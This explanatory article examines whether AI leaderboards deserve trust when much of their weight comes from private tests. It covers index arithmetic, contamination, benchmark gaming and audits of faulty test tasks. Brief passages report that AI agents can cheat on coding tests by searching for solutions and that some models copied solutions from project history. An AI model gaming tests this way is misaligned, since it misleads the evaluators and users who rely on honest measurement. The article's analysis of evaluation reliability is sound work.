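# Whether AI leaderboards can be trusted when part of the test mix is private

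## What a composite leaderboard is and which parts it keeps private

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on tests. Some leaderboards report one test, while others publish a composite index, which is a weighted average of each model's scores on several component tests. The index maker is the organisation that picks the tests, runs the models and publishes the ranking, and the developers are the companies or groups that build the models.

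The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a prominent composite index. Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests and compares AI models, has published versions of it since January 2024. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, averages nine component tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 57.

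Private tests supply 60% of that score, up from about 20% in June 2026. A test is private when its owner withholds the questions, the answers or both from the public and from developers. Private tests are appealing because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. However, outsiders can't repeat most of the measurement, and people disagree about how much trust such a ranking deserves.

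### Who uses the rankings

Journalists use the index to rank new models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder reported that its score of 61 put it "just ahead" of Claude Fable 5, at 60. The index maker's write-up, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), called the model narrowly the most intelligent on the index and also "effectively tied" with Fable 5. The gap is so small that a modest change of questions or weights could reverse it. Developers take part too. Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate Opus 5 before its release.

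Individual users use the index for quicker judgements. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) thought, from its chart of score against cost, that a new DeepSeek model might be the best value on the market. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) lists index scores in a gallery of 110 model designs as a broad check on each release, but warns that readers can't tell from a difference in score which design choice caused it.

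The component tests are also used separately. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the coding test of the software company Cognition, as Drew reports in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Using Cognition’s Coding Test*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists results for an earlier version of that test on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard. Matching figures on the two sites therefore come from the same measurement.

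### From nine tests to one number

To build the index, Artificial Analysis chooses the tests, runs every model on them, puts the results on a common scale, gives each test a weight and takes the average. The weight is the share of the composite score that a component test contributes. As a formula:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here s is a model's score on one test, from 0 to 1, and w is that test's weight. Version 5 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%.

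| Component test | What a model has to do | Size | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce spreadsheets, memos and slides for long business projects | 91 tasks | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated business apps | 657 tasks | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 tasks | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software well enough for a maintainer to accept it | 132 tasks | 15% | Yes |
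| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do complex technical work through a command line | 66 tasks | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research workflows through a command line | 70 tasks | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, and abstain when unsure | 3,000 questions | 15% | Yes |
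| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level academic questions | 1,000 questions | 10% | No |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the average. Accuracy counts for 10%, and the non-hallucination rate, which rewards a model for not making up answers, counts for 5%.

Artificial Analysis runs the models itself, between one and five times per task depending on the test. Each entry in its ranking is a model at a particular effort setting, which is how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task.

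Most of the tests already yield a percentage, but the percentages mean different things. On AutomationBench-AA, a model earns partial credit for each objective it completes, and loses all credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's guardrails. GDP.pdf tasks have nearly 13 criteria on average, and an attempt counts only if it meets all of them. The best model at the launch of v5 scored 33% on GDP.pdf. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would get about that score if the criteria were independent, though they surely aren't. So a 33% on GDP.pdf and a 33% on a test with partial credit may reflect very different levels of skill, but the formula counts them the same.

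AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is a rating, not a percentage. Part of the grading is pairwise: a language model compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation, or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis uses many of these comparisons to fit Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the scale used in chess, a model rated 100 points higher would win about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis also turns AA-Briefcase's pass-or-fail checks into artificial head-to-head matches so that they can count toward the same rating.

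Only the gaps between Elo ratings carry meaning, and the scale has no natural floor or ceiling. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes one model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, at 1000, and converts every rating with a simple rule:

s = (Elo − 500) / 2000, clipped to lie between 0 and 1

A rating of 500 or less scores 0, and a rating of 2500 scores 1. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort has a rating of 1796, which converts to 0.648 and, at a weight of 15%, adds 9.7 points to the index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811, and its extra 15 points of Elo add about 0.1 index points. The top fifteen entries, rated from 1811 down to 1653, are within 1.2 index points of each other. The gaps are this small because Artificial Analysis chose to spread the scale over 2000 points of Elo. If it had used the range from 1000 to 2000 instead and kept the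 15% weight, every gap among those fifteen would be twice as large.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, which adds 6.9 points to its total at a weight of 15%. Its 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science adds 8.9 points, its 68% on HLE-Diamond adds 6.8 and its 61% on CritPt adds 6.1. With the 9.7 points from AA-Briefcase, these tests contribute about 38.4 points and carry 65% of the weight. The model's total is 58, so the other four tests contribute about 19.6 points, which means it averaged about 56% on them.

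Raschka gives an example of a total that an outsider can recompute from the category scores. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. Each category carries a quarter of the weight, so the index score is their plain average, which comes to 26.05. The official total is 26.0. Elo ratings drift as new models join the comparisons, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. The match won't always be this close, because the rating on the website can change afterwards while the total doesn't.

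By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 5.5's lead of four percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, which is private, was worth 0.6 index points. Astra led Opus by four percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public and has the same weight, so the two leads cancelled out.

### How the private share reached 60%

The five private tests in v5 make up 60% of the total weight. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0 and AA-Omniscience count for 15% each, the CritPt hard subset for 10% and AutomationBench-AA for 5%. Artificial Analysis's methodology gives the same weights as the October announcement.

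The total depends on a broad use of "private". Artificial Analysis counted tests "with private test sets or held-out answers", and a test with held-out answers has public questions and keeps only the answers secret. The organisation's catalogue, *AI Model Evaluations*, tags four of the five tests "Private Dataset" but not CritPt v2. The announcement also claims that a majority of the index now rests on private datasets. That is true only if CritPt counts as one, because the share without it is exactly 50%.

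The private share grew quickly. In v4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June, AA-Omniscience carried 12% and CritPt 6%, for a total of 18%. Version 4.2, announced on 4 September, added AA-Briefcase at 15% and raised AA-Omniscience to 15% and CritPt to 10%, for a total of 40%. Artificial Analysis (2026) described this as double the old share, which is why the June figure is usually given as 20%.

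Later in September, in v4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced a public test of customer support in banking with AutomationBench-AA at the same 5% weight, which raised the private share to 45%. FrontierCode 2.0 accounted for all of the rise to 60% in October. To make room for it and Terminal-Bench-Science, Artificial Analysis dropped three public tests and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. From June to October, the private share rose by 42 percentage points, with 35 coming from three tests new to the index and 7 from heavier weights on two existing ones.

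### Contamination and gaming

The index maker attributes the shift to two problems that people often confuse. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers gather enormous amounts of text from the web, where popular tests appear alongside their answers and discussions of them. The model may then recall an answer it was supposed to work out. The risk is greater for older tests. Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, expect contamination in COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, because of its age and popularity alone. They also describe LiveBench, a public test that counters contamination without secrecy because its makers keep replacing the questions with new ones drawn from recent sources.

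Gaming means raising a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. It overlaps with contamination, since a developer who deliberately trains a model on leaked answers is doing both. Gaming does not require seeing the questions, however. Artificial Analysis names the three language models that compare AA-Briefcase submissions, so a developer could in principle train a model to write in the style those judges prefer. An agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own) can also cheat during the test by searching for the solution. In its FrontierCode runs, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any attempt that an automatic scanner flags for this.

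Artificial Analysis wrote in September that private test sets reduce "the ability for labs to game evaluations", and in October that FrontierCode's tasks stay private to avoid contamination. Secrecy addresses contamination more directly than it addresses gaming, because a developer can learn a lot from a test's format and grading alone.

### What exactly is secret

Private tests differ in what their owners hide and in who holds the secret.

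Artificial Analysis owns AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience and keeps their questions and answers private. For each, it has released a public sample of questions that others can run. The AA-Briefcase sample is an extra business project that doesn't count towards any model's score. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis adjusted the sample so that accuracy and hallucination rates on it are consistent with those on the private questions. When it revised the test for v5, it stopped scoring models on the 600 questions it had published with the first version.

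FrontierCode 2.0 and AutomationBench-AA also have secret questions and answers, but other companies own them and share them with Artificial Analysis, which makes the index. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode with more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which makes software that links business apps. Zapier publishes the test's code but withholds the 657 tasks that Artificial Analysis runs. For both tests, a leak from either the owner or Artificial Analysis could expose the secret material.

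FrontierCode is also limited because its tasks come from public software projects, and a project's own version of the change may already be online. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the project's own change in 80% of tasks. In the other 20%, then, something very close to the reference solution is public, although the task wording and grading criteria are private.

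The private part of CritPt is mainly its answers. Artificial Analysis listed only the "solutions" of the original CritPt among its held-out data, and the missing tag suggests that v2 works the same way. The physicists and other researchers behind CritPt run a grading server, which scores the model solutions that Artificial Analysis submits. For the original version, outsiders could apply to Artificial Analysis for access to the server. Version 5 of the index also keeps private which 40 of the 70 problems it counts, but the selection rule is public. Artificial Analysis removed the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

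Artificial Analysis discloses the design of all nine tests in v5, including the private ones. It publishes each test's name, number of tasks, number of attempts, scoring rule and weight, and for several it prints the prompts in full. An index maker could be more secretive and publish a score for, say, an "internal reasoning suite" without disclosing what the tasks look like, how many there are, who grades them or how much they count.

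For AA-Briefcase, for example, Artificial Analysis publishes the agent's instructions, the pass-or-fail grading prompt and the names of the judge models. It also discloses that the agent has up to 500 turns per task and no internet access. It does not publish the 91 task descriptions, the thousands of source files behind them or the grading criteria for each task.

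## The case for ranking models on private tests

The organisations that build private tests defend them with much the same argument. A high rank is worth money, so developers will prepare for any test they can read, and its scores then reflect preparation more than ability. Developers can't prepare this way for questions they have never seen. So a ranking based partly on private tests deserves more trust than a fully public one, even though outsiders can't reproduce all of it.

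Artificial Analysis presents its private tests mainly as a way to prevent gaming, while Cognition is more concerned about contamination. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Introducing FrontierCode* that Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks but would open the evaluation to all developers. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services for AI, goes furthest. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) announced rankings from its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), based on private datasets that "can't be gamed".

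### Why public tests lose their value

AI companies clearly have a commercial reason to want high leaderboard scores. When Artificial Analysis dropped three public tests from its index in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that AI companies had long cited those tests in their marketing, and that developers and corporate buyers watch the index closely. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in Scale AI's announcement that companies have an incentive to game leaderboards "in order to one-up one another".

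A public test can lose its value even if nobody cheats. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who filter known tests out of their training data can still train on the questions through other datasets that reuse them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination as one reason the company stopped using a leading public coding test.

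The weakest step is the claim that developers never see a private test. To test a model through its developer's service, the index maker has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer may log it. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose takers can remember and pass on only a little of what they saw.

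By default, Scale AI admitted a model to a SEAL leaderboard only if none of the developer's models had already been tested on those questions. It allowed exceptions for major launches, but greyed out those entries and noted the risk from earlier exposure to the questions. It also planned to refresh the leaderboards several times a year.

The Artificial Analysis index doesn't follow Scale AI's default rule. Anthropic's models led AA-Briefcase in September 2026, and newer Anthropic models led it in October. According to Artificial Analysis, the update between the two rankings changed only how it fits the ratings, so the tasks were the same. Scale AI's rule would have made the newer models ineligible. Anthropic may well have kept no record of the tasks, but readers of the index have to assume this.

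### Randomness as a deterrent

In economics, strategic opacity means keeping secret how people will be judged, to stop them from gaming the rules. A closely related idea is to make the judgement partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a decision-maker, such as a university, that accepts or rejects applicants by a score. Applicants can raise their scores with effort, for instance by cramming, but this doesn't make them better qualified.

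In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100 and applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 50. Gaining each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance, so an applicant will add up to two points to get in, but not three. If the university sets the cutoff at 50, unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 cram and get in. A cutoff of 52 admits all the qualified applicants and no one else, but those at 50 and 51 have to cram.

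Suppose instead that the university accepts applicants who score 49 a third of the time, those who score 50 two-thirds of the time, and everyone who scores 51 or more. An extra point then adds at most one-third to an applicant's chance of acceptance but takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance, so nobody gains by cramming. With one applicant at each score, this lottery produces two-thirds of a wrong decision on average. The bar at 52 produced no wrong decisions, but the cramming it caused took effort equal to the value of one acceptance. Braverman and Garg subtract the wasted effort of qualified applicants from the accuracy of the decisions, and by that measure the lottery is better.

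However, the university announces the lottery's odds and commits to them rather than keeping them secret. Braverman and Garg dismiss secrecy as impractical because some information is bound to leak. They also show that the lottery is unstable without a binding commitment. Once nobody crams, the university would do better to accept everyone at 50 or above, and applicants who expect this will start cramming again.

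Truong and colleagues apply the result to AI through a hidden test set that keeps changing. A developer can't predict its exact score on such a test, so it gains less from tuning a model for particular questions. The result gives weaker support to a test like FrontierCode 2.0, because its tasks are fixed and model developers face uncertainty only while those tasks stay secret.

### Hidden weights

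Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, study a case closer to a composite index, where a worker's pay depends on a weighted sum of two results. They trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. They also discuss the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, a composite index with public weights. Some schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

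A small example shows how hidden weights could help. Suppose an index is a weighted average of scores for coding and writing, and a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between them. Raising the coding score by one point takes 1 unit, and raising the writing score by one point takes 1.5. If the weights are known to be 80% for coding and 20% for writing, the developer can see that a unit of effort adds 0.8 points to the index score when it goes to coding and only 0.13 when it goes to writing. It therefore puts all its effort into coding, and its model scores 80 on the index even though it can't write.

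Now suppose the developer knows only that the index maker will toss a coin between 80/20 and 20/80 after the model is finished. Three of its options are:

| Coding points | Writing points | Index score at 80/20 | Index score at 20/80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 70 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The developer gives up 1.5 points in coding for each point it gains in writing. This lowers its index score by 1 point if the coin favours coding and raises it by 0.5 if the coin favours writing. The exchange is therefore worthwhile only while an index point matters more than twice as much to the developer in the bad case, when the coin favours writing, as in the good one.

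A risk-averse developer values points more when it has fewer of them. If the value of a point is inversely proportional to the score, the developer stops at 70 and 20, where its score would be 60 in the good case and 30 in the bad one. A more cautious developer would move closer to 40 and 40. In the paper's model, measurements are noisy and the developer also chooses its total effort, but the hidden weights work the same way.

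The result depends on several assumptions, and the example shows what happens without them:

- **The possible weights must differ a lot.** If the coin decided between 60/40 and 40/60, a point of writing would lose the developer 0.5 in one case and gain it nothing in the other. It would go back to coding alone.
- **The developer must dislike risk enough.** A developer that cares only about its average score prefers 50 to 45 and stays with coding. The prestige of first place could even make risk attractive. If the best rival has 65 points, the developer can win only by putting more than three-quarters of its effort into coding and hoping for the right weights.
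- **Users must want balance.** The developer gave up 30 points of coding for 20 points of writing, which is a loss for anyone who values the two equally.
- **The developer must know something that the index maker doesn't.** An index maker that knew this developer's costs could publish weights of 40/60. Effort would then earn 0.4 points per unit on either skill, and the developer would lose nothing by working on both. An index can't do this for every developer at once, though, because it has to use the same weights for all of them.

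### Hidden questions with public weights

The Artificial Analysis index hides questions, not weights, so the theory of hidden weights supports it only by analogy.

Truong, Wang and colleagues present a model that fits better in *Strategic Evaluation*. Their evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to users, while the developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. If the evaluator instead tests one task drawn at random from a private list, the developer trains for everything it thinks could be on the list, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. This works even if the developer isn't risk-averse, because training this way maximises its expected score.

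How well it works depends on what the developer expects. The paper proves that the loss to users, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × (distance between the developer's expectations and the tasks' real importance)

Here B is the largest possible gap in score between two models on a single task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. A developer that understands what users need but doesn't know what is on the test will build a good model for them. However, developers know a lot about the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, including their formats, grading rules and subject areas. Secrecy might lead a developer to prepare for every kind of code change a maintainer could ask for, but it gives the developer little reason to work on abilities plainly outside the nine tests.

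The benefit also shrinks as developers learn what is tested. In the repeated-round version of the model, the developer sees each round's tasks afterwards, and the limit on the loss becomes 4B × m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks seen so far and N is the number of tasks that matter. With 1,000 such tasks and 50 tested per round, the limit is about 5% of its maximum after one round and 50% after twenty. Private test tasks should leak more slowly, since the owner doesn't publish them after each round.

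Testing fewer tasks at a time slows the leak but makes scores noisier. If a model can pass half of the 1,000 tasks, its score on a random 50 will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, far more than the one-point gap between the top two models in version 5 of the index. Replacing old questions with similar new ones isn't enough either, because the developer has already learned what kind of task to expect. *Strategic Evaluation* recommends that evaluators keep looking for important abilities their tests miss and add tasks to cover them.

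### When preparing for the test is real improvement

Braverman and Garg assume that applicants who raise their scores don't become any better qualified. This fits a developer that trains its model on leaked answers, but not one that trains its model to write code that maintainers will accept, because that model will do better on FrontierCode and also be more useful. In *Strategic Evaluation*, all effort on tested tasks produces real improvement, and the only harm is that developers neglect the untested ones.

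If preparing for a test leads mostly to real improvement, a public test helps by showing developers what to work on, and keeping the test private removes some of that guidance. Truong and colleagues accept that transparency can be the better choice in this case.

Cognition seems to assume a mixture of the two. It hides the tasks, but it opened the evaluation to developers, hoping to speed up progress, and it describes in detail what it rewards. For example, it explained that in version 2.0 a model should fix every instance of a bug, even if the instructions mention only one. A developer that trains its model to do this will score higher, and programmers will welcome the change. Cognition keeps the tasks secret to stop models from recalling solutions, because recall doesn't make a model more useful to anyone.

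Some ways of gaming a benchmark don't require knowing its tasks, and Cognition handles these separately. Before a task enters FrontierCode, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then fixes any flaw that let it pass.

### The reply to the charge that nobody can check

Outsiders can't verify scores on private tests. Defenders can reply that a score on a leaked test may be repeatable without accurately measuring how well a model solves new problems. Suppose a model can solve 50% of new problems of some kind, but scores 63% on a public test because it remembers some of the answers. Anyone who reruns the test will get about 63%. Rerunning it would expose a mistake in how the index maker ran the test, but not the 13 points that come from memory.

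The reply is valid, but it establishes only that a repeatable score can be wrong. To prefer the private score, a reader must also believe that its errors are smaller, which outsiders can't easily check. Al-Lawati and colleagues take contamination seriously, but they still count the barrier to independent verification as a drawback of private testing. They would rather publish tests in an encoded form that models can answer but can't learn from.

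Cognition offers some evidence that FrontierCode is accurate. Lu and colleagues called its scores "the most accurate ranking currently available" because their analysis found 81% fewer grading errors than in other leading coding tests. Cognition also reports that version 2.0 separates models more clearly than version 1.1, with Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 growing from 10 percentage points to 28. These are good reasons to like the test, but they come from careful grading and harder tasks, which a public test could also have.

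Scale AI conceded part of the objection when it launched its leaderboards. It promised to publish details of its methods and said it planned to have trusted outside organisations help review its work.

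## The case against trusting a ranking that outsiders cannot rerun

Scale AI's promise of outside review grants the main point of the people who distrust private tests. In their view, a published score is believable largely because other people could have shown it to be wrong and haven't. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A result earns trust in proportion to the chance that someone would find its errors.
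2. Outsiders can't find errors in questions, answer keys or grading that they can't see.
3. The index maker can see them, but has weaker reasons to look.
4. So every point of weight that goes to a private test lowers the trust the ranking deserves.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 critical studies. It concluded that AI tests should face the same demands for transparency as the models they measure.

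### What a clean record is worth

The link between trust and discovery has a simple basis in probability. Let e be the chance that a new test has a serious fault, and d the chance that somebody reports the fault if it exists. If nobody has reported one, the chance that it is there anyway is

e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + 1 − e)

Suppose 30% of new tests have a serious fault. If outsiders can read a test and would report a serious fault 80% of the time, the chance that it has one falls to 8% when none is reported. If only the owner can read the test, and a serious fault would become public 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 26%.

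The formula also shows why "in proportion" is too strong. A careful owner might start with a 5% chance of a serious fault. Even if such a fault had only a 20% chance of being discovered, a clean record would lower the chance that one exists to 4%, which is less than for the public test. Cognition could claim to be such an owner because it vets FrontierCode tasks carefully. But outsiders have to rely on Cognition's own account of how well the vetting works, and careful review has failed before.

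### Four ways to check a score

| Check | What it involves | What it can reveal | On a private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Repeating the test oneself | Mistakes in how the index maker ran the model | Impossible without the owner's help |
| Recompute | Redoing the averaging from published scores | Wrong arithmetic or weights | Still possible |
| Audit | Having a trusted outsider inspect the secret parts | Wrong answers and faulty grading | Possible only if the owner agrees |
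| Corroborate | Comparing with independent results | Scores out of line with other evidence | Possible but weaker, because nobody else has the same questions |

Outsiders can recompute the whole average in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, but they can rerun only the four public tests, which carry 40% of the weight. Auditing a public test takes no special arrangement, because anyone can read the questions and answers.

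Rerunning a test mostly reveals practical problems. SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test that OpenAI has stopped using, asks models to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. When Epoch AI ran it, 16 tasks didn't work reliably on its machines, typically because they needed internet access or incompatible software versions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Leaving out tasks can change a score as much as a real difference between models would. A model that passes 75% of 477 tasks would score anywhere from about 71.5% to 76% on all 500, depending on the missing 23. Because the test is public, anyone can run those 23 tasks to find the model's full score.

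### What readers found in public tests

People found most of the known errors by reading the questions. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

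In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't specify. For one task, the model could pass only if it created a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features beyond those in the instructions. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI picked tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole test. But 82 faulty tasks are already 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If all 82 were unsolvable, no model could honestly score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

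This is only partly a success for outside scrutiny, since OpenAI had helped to make the test and could have checked it even if it were private. SWE-Bench Pro, a later coding test from Scale AI, is a better example. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation in July, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Engineers, working five to a task, put the figure at 249, or 34.1%. In one case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

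Outsiders have repeatedly criticized Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500-question test from which HLE-Diamond descends. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, compared the answers to the exam's biology and chemistry questions with the published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set that it had vetted. The exam's makers hadn't required reviewers to spend more than five minutes checking a solution.

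The makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), then did their own count and reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that experts disputed 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the figure for those subjects rose to 25%, so part of the disagreement with FutureHouse is over how many experts it takes to call an answer wrong. The makers also offered the public rewards for reporting faulty questions, which works only if the public can read the questions.

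Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They judged 668 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 1,832 repaired or uncertain questions may not all have wrong answers, because some repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions needed expertise that the reviewers lacked. Still, seven leading models scored between 8 and 11.5 percentage points higher on the repaired exam.

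Alibaba develops one of those models, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its model gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0. More importantly, Alibaba published its revisions, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check them.

### When the owner corrects a private test

Artificial Analysis also found errors in one of its own tests, AA-Omniscience. For version 5 of the index, it revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions" but didn't state in its announcement how many there were. It also dropped many other questions, including those that had become too easy, and added new ones. The test shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000.

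Models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version's headline scale, but the median drop was only 0.6, so some models probably lost much more than most. An outsider can't tell whether they lost points because the new questions are harder, because they used to get credit for wrong answers, or because a "correction" introduced a new mistake. With Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, a reader can compare three groups' judgements of the same questions.

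CritPt, the physics test with held-out answers, has the same problem. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted what it called "grading robustness improvements" from the test's authors and regraded every model. Outsiders could compare the old and new scores but could not tell whether the new grading was right.

Outsiders can still see part of the test, because Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Omniscience. If reviewers checked 600 questions drawn at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate on the full test was below 0.5%. But Artificial Analysis chooses the sample. Even if models score similarly on the sample and the private questions, the two sets may contain different shares of errors. An owner may also check the questions it's about to publish more carefully than the rest.

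The way a test was built can suggest whether its private tasks are faulty. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro didn't cover the tasks taken from private code, but the test's builders made them the same way as the public ones, by automatically converting past code changes. OpenAI traced many of the faults it found to that method, so the private tasks probably have similar ones. Outsiders can use this kind of inference to justify suspicion of a private test, but not to identify the bad tasks or correct the scores.

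### Who has reasons to look

An index maker that finds a fault has to pay for new runs and admit that its published ranking was inaccurate, while a developer whose model lost points to a wrong answer key gains by exposing it. OpenAI and Alibaba have both audited tests on which their own models compete, which gives some support to the claim that outsiders have stronger motives to find faults.

Those motives also affect what outsiders look for. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only tasks that its model often failed, which was a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions but a poor way to find tests that accept bad ones. In the broader audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of all tasks was a test too weak to catch incomplete work, a flaw that a developer has less reason to complain about.

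The index maker's record is also better than one would expect from this argument. In mid-June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's audit, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from a separate ranking, its Coding Agent Index. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied the solution from a project's history. In the revised ranking, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

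In September, Artificial Analysis corrected a fault in its setup for SciCode, a public science-coding test that was then part of the main index. The 60-second time limit had failed correct but slow programs, so Artificial Analysis raised it to 300 seconds and regraded the models.

Both of those tests were public, and Artificial Analysis may have acted partly because someone else could have exposed the problem first. The corrections to AA-Omniscience are better evidence of good faith, since no outsider could have forced them. An index maker that sells itself on reliability has reasons to look for errors, but they are probably weaker than a rival's, and its commercial ties to the developers it ranks may weaken them further. Its customers also can't see how hard it looked.

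### How much private weight costs a ranking

Undiscovered errors in a private test wouldn't necessarily change the order of the models. If a wrong answer key lowers every model's score by five points, the scores are misleading but the ranking stays the same.

Repairs to Humanity's Last Exam broke one tie among the seven models on the full exam, but no model overtook another. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The repairs raised DeepSeek V3.2's score most, by 11.5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's least, by 7.8. At the exam's 10% weight in version 4.2 of the index, this 3.7-point difference would have narrowed the gap between the two models by about 0.4 index points, a small effect for such a badly flawed test but a large part of a one-point lead.

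In version 5, private tests carry 60% of the weight, so errors in them that favour Claude Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra by an average of 1.7 percentage points would account for Opus's entire one-point lead. Opus also leads the best models whose trained parameters anyone can download by 26 points. Errors in the private tests would have to favour Opus by an average of 43 points to account for that gap.

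When private tests count toward a ranking, its near-ties deserve less trust, but its broad order is much less affected. The argument against private tests also depends on the assumption that an identical public test would measure ability equally well. If publishing the test would contaminate it, the index maker has to weigh the errors that readers would find against the errors that contamination would cause.

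### The dispute over the margin of error

Artificial Analysis estimates that its index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats of every test with certain models. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. In September 2026, after version 4.2 came out, a commenter on a programmers' forum quoted the estimate and complained about it. The commenter wanted to see the results behind the figure and asked whether anyone had reviewed the methods.

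It is reasonable to ask Artificial Analysis for the score from each repeat, and it could publish those scores without revealing any private questions. The complaint is not evidence that the estimate is wrong, however.

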